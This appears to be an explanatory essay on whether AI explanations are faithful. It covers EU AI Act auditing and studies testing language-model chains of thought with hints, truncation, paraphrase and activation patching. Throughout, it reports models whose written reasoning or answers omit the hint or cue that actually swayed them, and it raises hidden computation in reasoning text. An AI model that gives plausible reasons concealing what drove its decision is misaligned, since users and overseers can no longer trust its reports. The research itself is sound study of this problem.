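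So it seems a mistake to expect too much from notices. BEUC wants explanations to help consumers identify infringements of the AI Act, and suggests that they could reveal biased data or poor validation. One person's explanation can hardly do that, because bias shows up in comparisons between people. BEUC's other proposal is more practical. Consumers would ask for an explanation and, if it suggested that something was wrong, complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The notice would have to be clear and true enough to support a complaint, and the authority would investigate.

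The amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, lets the AI Office, the EU's own supervisor, order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. The Office can also appoint outside auditors, question staff on the premises and fine companies that supply misleading information. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to be truthful, which partly answers Bordt and colleagues. But these powers cover only some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities oversee an ordinary bank's credit model.

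Auditors also need records. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the Act's duties to keep logs and technical documentation for Annex III systems start only in December 2027, about 16 months after the right to an explanation does. Even then, the documentation will describe how a system's parts fit together in general, and the logs will list events, but neither has to show how the parts combined to produce a particular decision.

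For a simple credit model, an auditor can make up for this by running the model again on the applicant's data. That may not work if the system includes a language model. The same paper cites an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab, who gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. They got 80 different answers because the computation varied with the load on the server. An auditor who reruns such a system a year later may be explaining a different decision from the one the applicant wants to contest.

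## Language models that explain themselves in words

Suppose the hospital replaces its network with a language model that reads each patient's record, rates the risk and explains the rating. Within seconds, the model can write one paragraph for the doctor, a simpler one for the patient and a technical one for the developer. With rules and heatmaps, people often had to accept a less faithful explanation to get a readable one. Because a language model can easily produce readable text, readers gain nothing by accepting a less faithful explanation from it.

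Markus and colleagues' advice to put interpretability first in conversations with patients is therefore hard to apply to self-explanations, because every paragraph the model writes is likely to be interpretable, even if it is false. The language model that wrote the earlier paragraph about the woman in bed six had seen only her record and a score it had not produced. A model that explains its own rating might have better information, but fluent text is not evidence that it does.

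### Before the answer or after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. If the model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The explanation is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that produced the answer.

A model can also write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers, so the answer can depend on that reasoning. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before a separate, usually shorter, answer.

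*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways in which a chain of thought can fail to show how the model reached its answer. The model may give the same answer whatever it writes. It may use the extra text to do computation that the words don't describe. Or the wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see.

A model's written reasoning can correctly explain its answer even if the reasoning had no effect on that answer. The hospital's model might rate a patient as high-risk as soon as it processes the words "heart failure", then write a paragraph that correctly gives heart failure as the reason. Reasoning that does affect the answer can also be incomplete, because it may leave out something else that affected the answer.

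### Adding a hint

One way to test an explanation is to give the model a reason for its answer that the researcher already knows about:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say A.
2. She asks again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. If the model now answers B, the hint probably caused the change.
4. She checks whether the explanation mentions the hint.

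The result is the share of changed answers whose explanation mentions the hint. If the hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000, only those 200 are counted. If 78 of their explanations mention the hint, the result is 39%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They put misleading cues into prompts, for example by arranging the correct answers to the sample questions in a pattern. The models followed the cues, but in their reasoning they gave other reasons for their answers.

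Reasoning models do better, but not uniformly. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied with the kind of hint, and models mentioned those that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

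Where the reader looks also makes a large difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for mentions of the hint in both the reasoning and the final answer, in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A developer who reads the reasoning would find the hint in nearly 88% of these cases, but a user who sees only the answer would find it in about a third. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The counts don't establish that, because an answer is a summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

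Even deciding whether a text mentions a hint is difficult. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search can also count a text that mentions the professor only in passing, after reaching the answer some other way.

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores hints gives no changed answers to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this a vanishing signal and quotes Anthropic's 2025 admission that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

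### False or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text omits most of what happened inside the model, so leaving out the hint does not make the rest of the explanation false.

Zaman and Srivastava had models write up to 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group of $k$ would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4b, a small model, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor hint was close to 90%. For hints hidden in metadata or in black squares beside the answers, larger groups hardly raised the chance for the small models. They conclude that much of the failure to mention the professor hint is due to incompleteness.

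The 90% is less impressive than it looks because it counts a mention in any of 16 texts, and a doctor reads only one explanation. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, that figure would be only 1.6%, so the flat curves may just reflect hints that models hardly ever mention.

Omission and falsehood are different faults, but if a patient's postcode changed her rating, an explanation that leaves it out still hides what she would most want to dispute.

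### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the reasoning makes any difference to the answer. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and altered its chains of thought in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
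- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They had another model reword it.

In one question, 30% of the fictional Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original reasoning multiplies the two figures to get 7.2%, which is one of the options. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model continued from there and got 6%, which was not an option. It chose 4.67%, the nearest lower option. The written steps clearly affected that answer.

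On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the large model's written reasoning changed its answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did. This is probably because a capable model doesn't need written steps for an easy question. Giving the large model rows of dots in place of reasoning did not improve its accuracy, which is evidence against hidden computation. Rewording its reasoning hardly changed its accuracy, which is evidence against hidden codes. These were ordinary chat models from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for models since trained to reason at length.

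Zaman and Srivastava applied the dots test to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In many settings, removing the text changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and for one small model the figure reached 60%. They then separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer, given question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it:

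$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose the professor's answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning written with it gives 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. That reasoning supports the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

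With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. They take this as evidence that such reasoning is more than a story made up afterwards. The effect does show that the text helped cause the answer, but a text can do that without truthfully describing why the model gave the answer. If a patient's postcode leads the model to write a one-sided argument about her heart failure, and that argument then produces a high rating, the doctor still doesn't know that the postcode was involved.

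### Predicting the answer to a related question

A third kind of test, described earlier, measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor guesses first without the explanation and then with it, so only the explanation changes between the two guesses.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieves:

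$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has closed 30% of the gap to 100%. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs came from real records that differed in at most two facts. Five other language models acted as predictors.

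Every model's explanations helped, closing 11% to 37% of the gap. They helped most on diabetes (43%) and least on moral dilemmas (6%). But about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contradicting an explanation that looks reasonable on its own.

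The wider results mostly don't suggest that models hide their biases, although such cases do. In income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but no more common than usual when race, sex or age changed. The models seem to have had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts.

The study also replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer:

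| Model family | Gap closed by the model's own explanation | Gap closed by another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which is evidence that they contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. But the outsider's explanations gave about nine-tenths of the same gain. These explanations therefore help with prediction mostly because they give a sensible account of why *some* model would give that answer, much like the original paragraph about the woman in bed six.

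Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both human readers and language models, using yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge. Explanations helped both groups predict the explaining model's other answers. A chain of thought is written before the answer and can affect it, but it helped the language models predict no better than an explanation written afterward. The weaker predictor gained 30.2 percentage points with a chain of thought and 31.5 with an explanation written afterward, while the stronger one gained 14.9 and 15.6.

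### Tests that disagree

Tests of written explanations conflict at least as much as tests of attributions do. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, published in August 2026, applied two tests to explanations that four models wrote after answering. In the first, the model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, and the original counts as faithful if reading the new version changes the model's answer. The second averages three scores, one of which comes from a similar rewriting check.

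These two measures, as mentioned earlier, gave opposite results on about 48% of cases in one set of questions. Across all six sets, they disagreed on 50.4%, about as often as two coin tosses would. Some of the conflict comes from the second test's relative cutoff. An explanation counts as faithful only if its score reaches the 75th percentile for that model and set of questions, so it can fail because other explanations scored higher.

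The rewriting test also has a more basic weakness. It measures whether a model follows an explanation it is given. A model that followed any explanation it was given would always pass, even if its original explanations had nothing to do with its answers.

### Comparing the text with the model's activations

All these tests use only the model's input and output text. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, examined the model's internal computation with a method called *activation patching*. They ran a model on a question and stored its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. They replaced a few words in the question so that the correct answer changed, and ran the model again. During the second run, they pasted in one stored activation at a time and recorded how far the original answer's probability recovered. A large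 recovery means the activation mattered for the answer.

Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of what produced the answer. Yeo and colleagues made a second map for the explanation and scored how similar the two were, where 100 means the patterns are identical. On commonsense questions, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model scored 18 before its developers trained it to follow instructions and 39 afterwards.

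Another measure, which compares Shapley values for the answer and the explanation, gave very different results from patching. It scored the instruction-trained 9-billion-parameter model at 89 and the 27-billion one at 15, while patching scored them at 39 and 37. Yeo and colleagues argue that patching is more reliable because Shapley values depend on combinations of words that the model would never normally be given.

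An explanation can be false even when the maps are similar. If the hospital's model wrote "her postcode played no part", the word "postcode" in the record could strongly influence both the rating and that sentence, so the maps would match even though the sentence was false.

Zaman and Srivastava used a different method, the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. In reasoning that never mentioned the professor, words from the hint still appeared among the top five candidates at some points, often near "answer" or "however". This suggests that the hint remained active while the model wrote about other things, though the lens alone cannot show that the hint affected the answer.

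Yeo and colleagues accept that nobody can establish complete fidelity without working out what billions of parameters do. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, because they had no independent account of the model's reasoning to compare with its written reasoning. Models built to base their predictions on named concepts can avoid this problem only for the last step, from concepts to prediction.

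### Worked solutions and reasons for acting

A student who asks a tutoring program why 7.2% of Huhulians own at least four televisions wants to learn how to take a percentage of a percentage. The worked solution has to be correct and clear. The program may have reached the answer without using the steps it wrote, but the student loses nothing, and her teacher can check the steps by hand. Moshkovitz and colleagues demand fidelity from explanations that are presented as reflecting a model, which a worked solution is not.

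Now suppose the same program gives her essay a low mark, and she asks why. The program's explanation is that her argument is weak, but it marked her down because the essay was too short. She rewrites the argument at the same length and gets the same mark. This time she needed the actual reason for the mark, even if the comment about her argument was fair.

Readers can easily mistake an explanation of a fact for an explanation of the model's output, because both use the word "because". If a doctor asks the hospital's model why a patient is high-risk, the reply "because her heart failure has worsened" could explain why the patient is at risk or why the model rated her that way. The doctor can check the first explanation against the record. If it is correct, she will probably assume that the second is too, although the record is no evidence of why the model gave the rating.

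The average results are not good enough for claims about the rating. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that its measure may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters, and a patient cannot tell whether her explanation is misleading. The hospital can instead test the specific claim, for example by changing only the postcode in her record and comparing the ratings. Staff should run both versions several times, because the model's ratings of the same record may vary.
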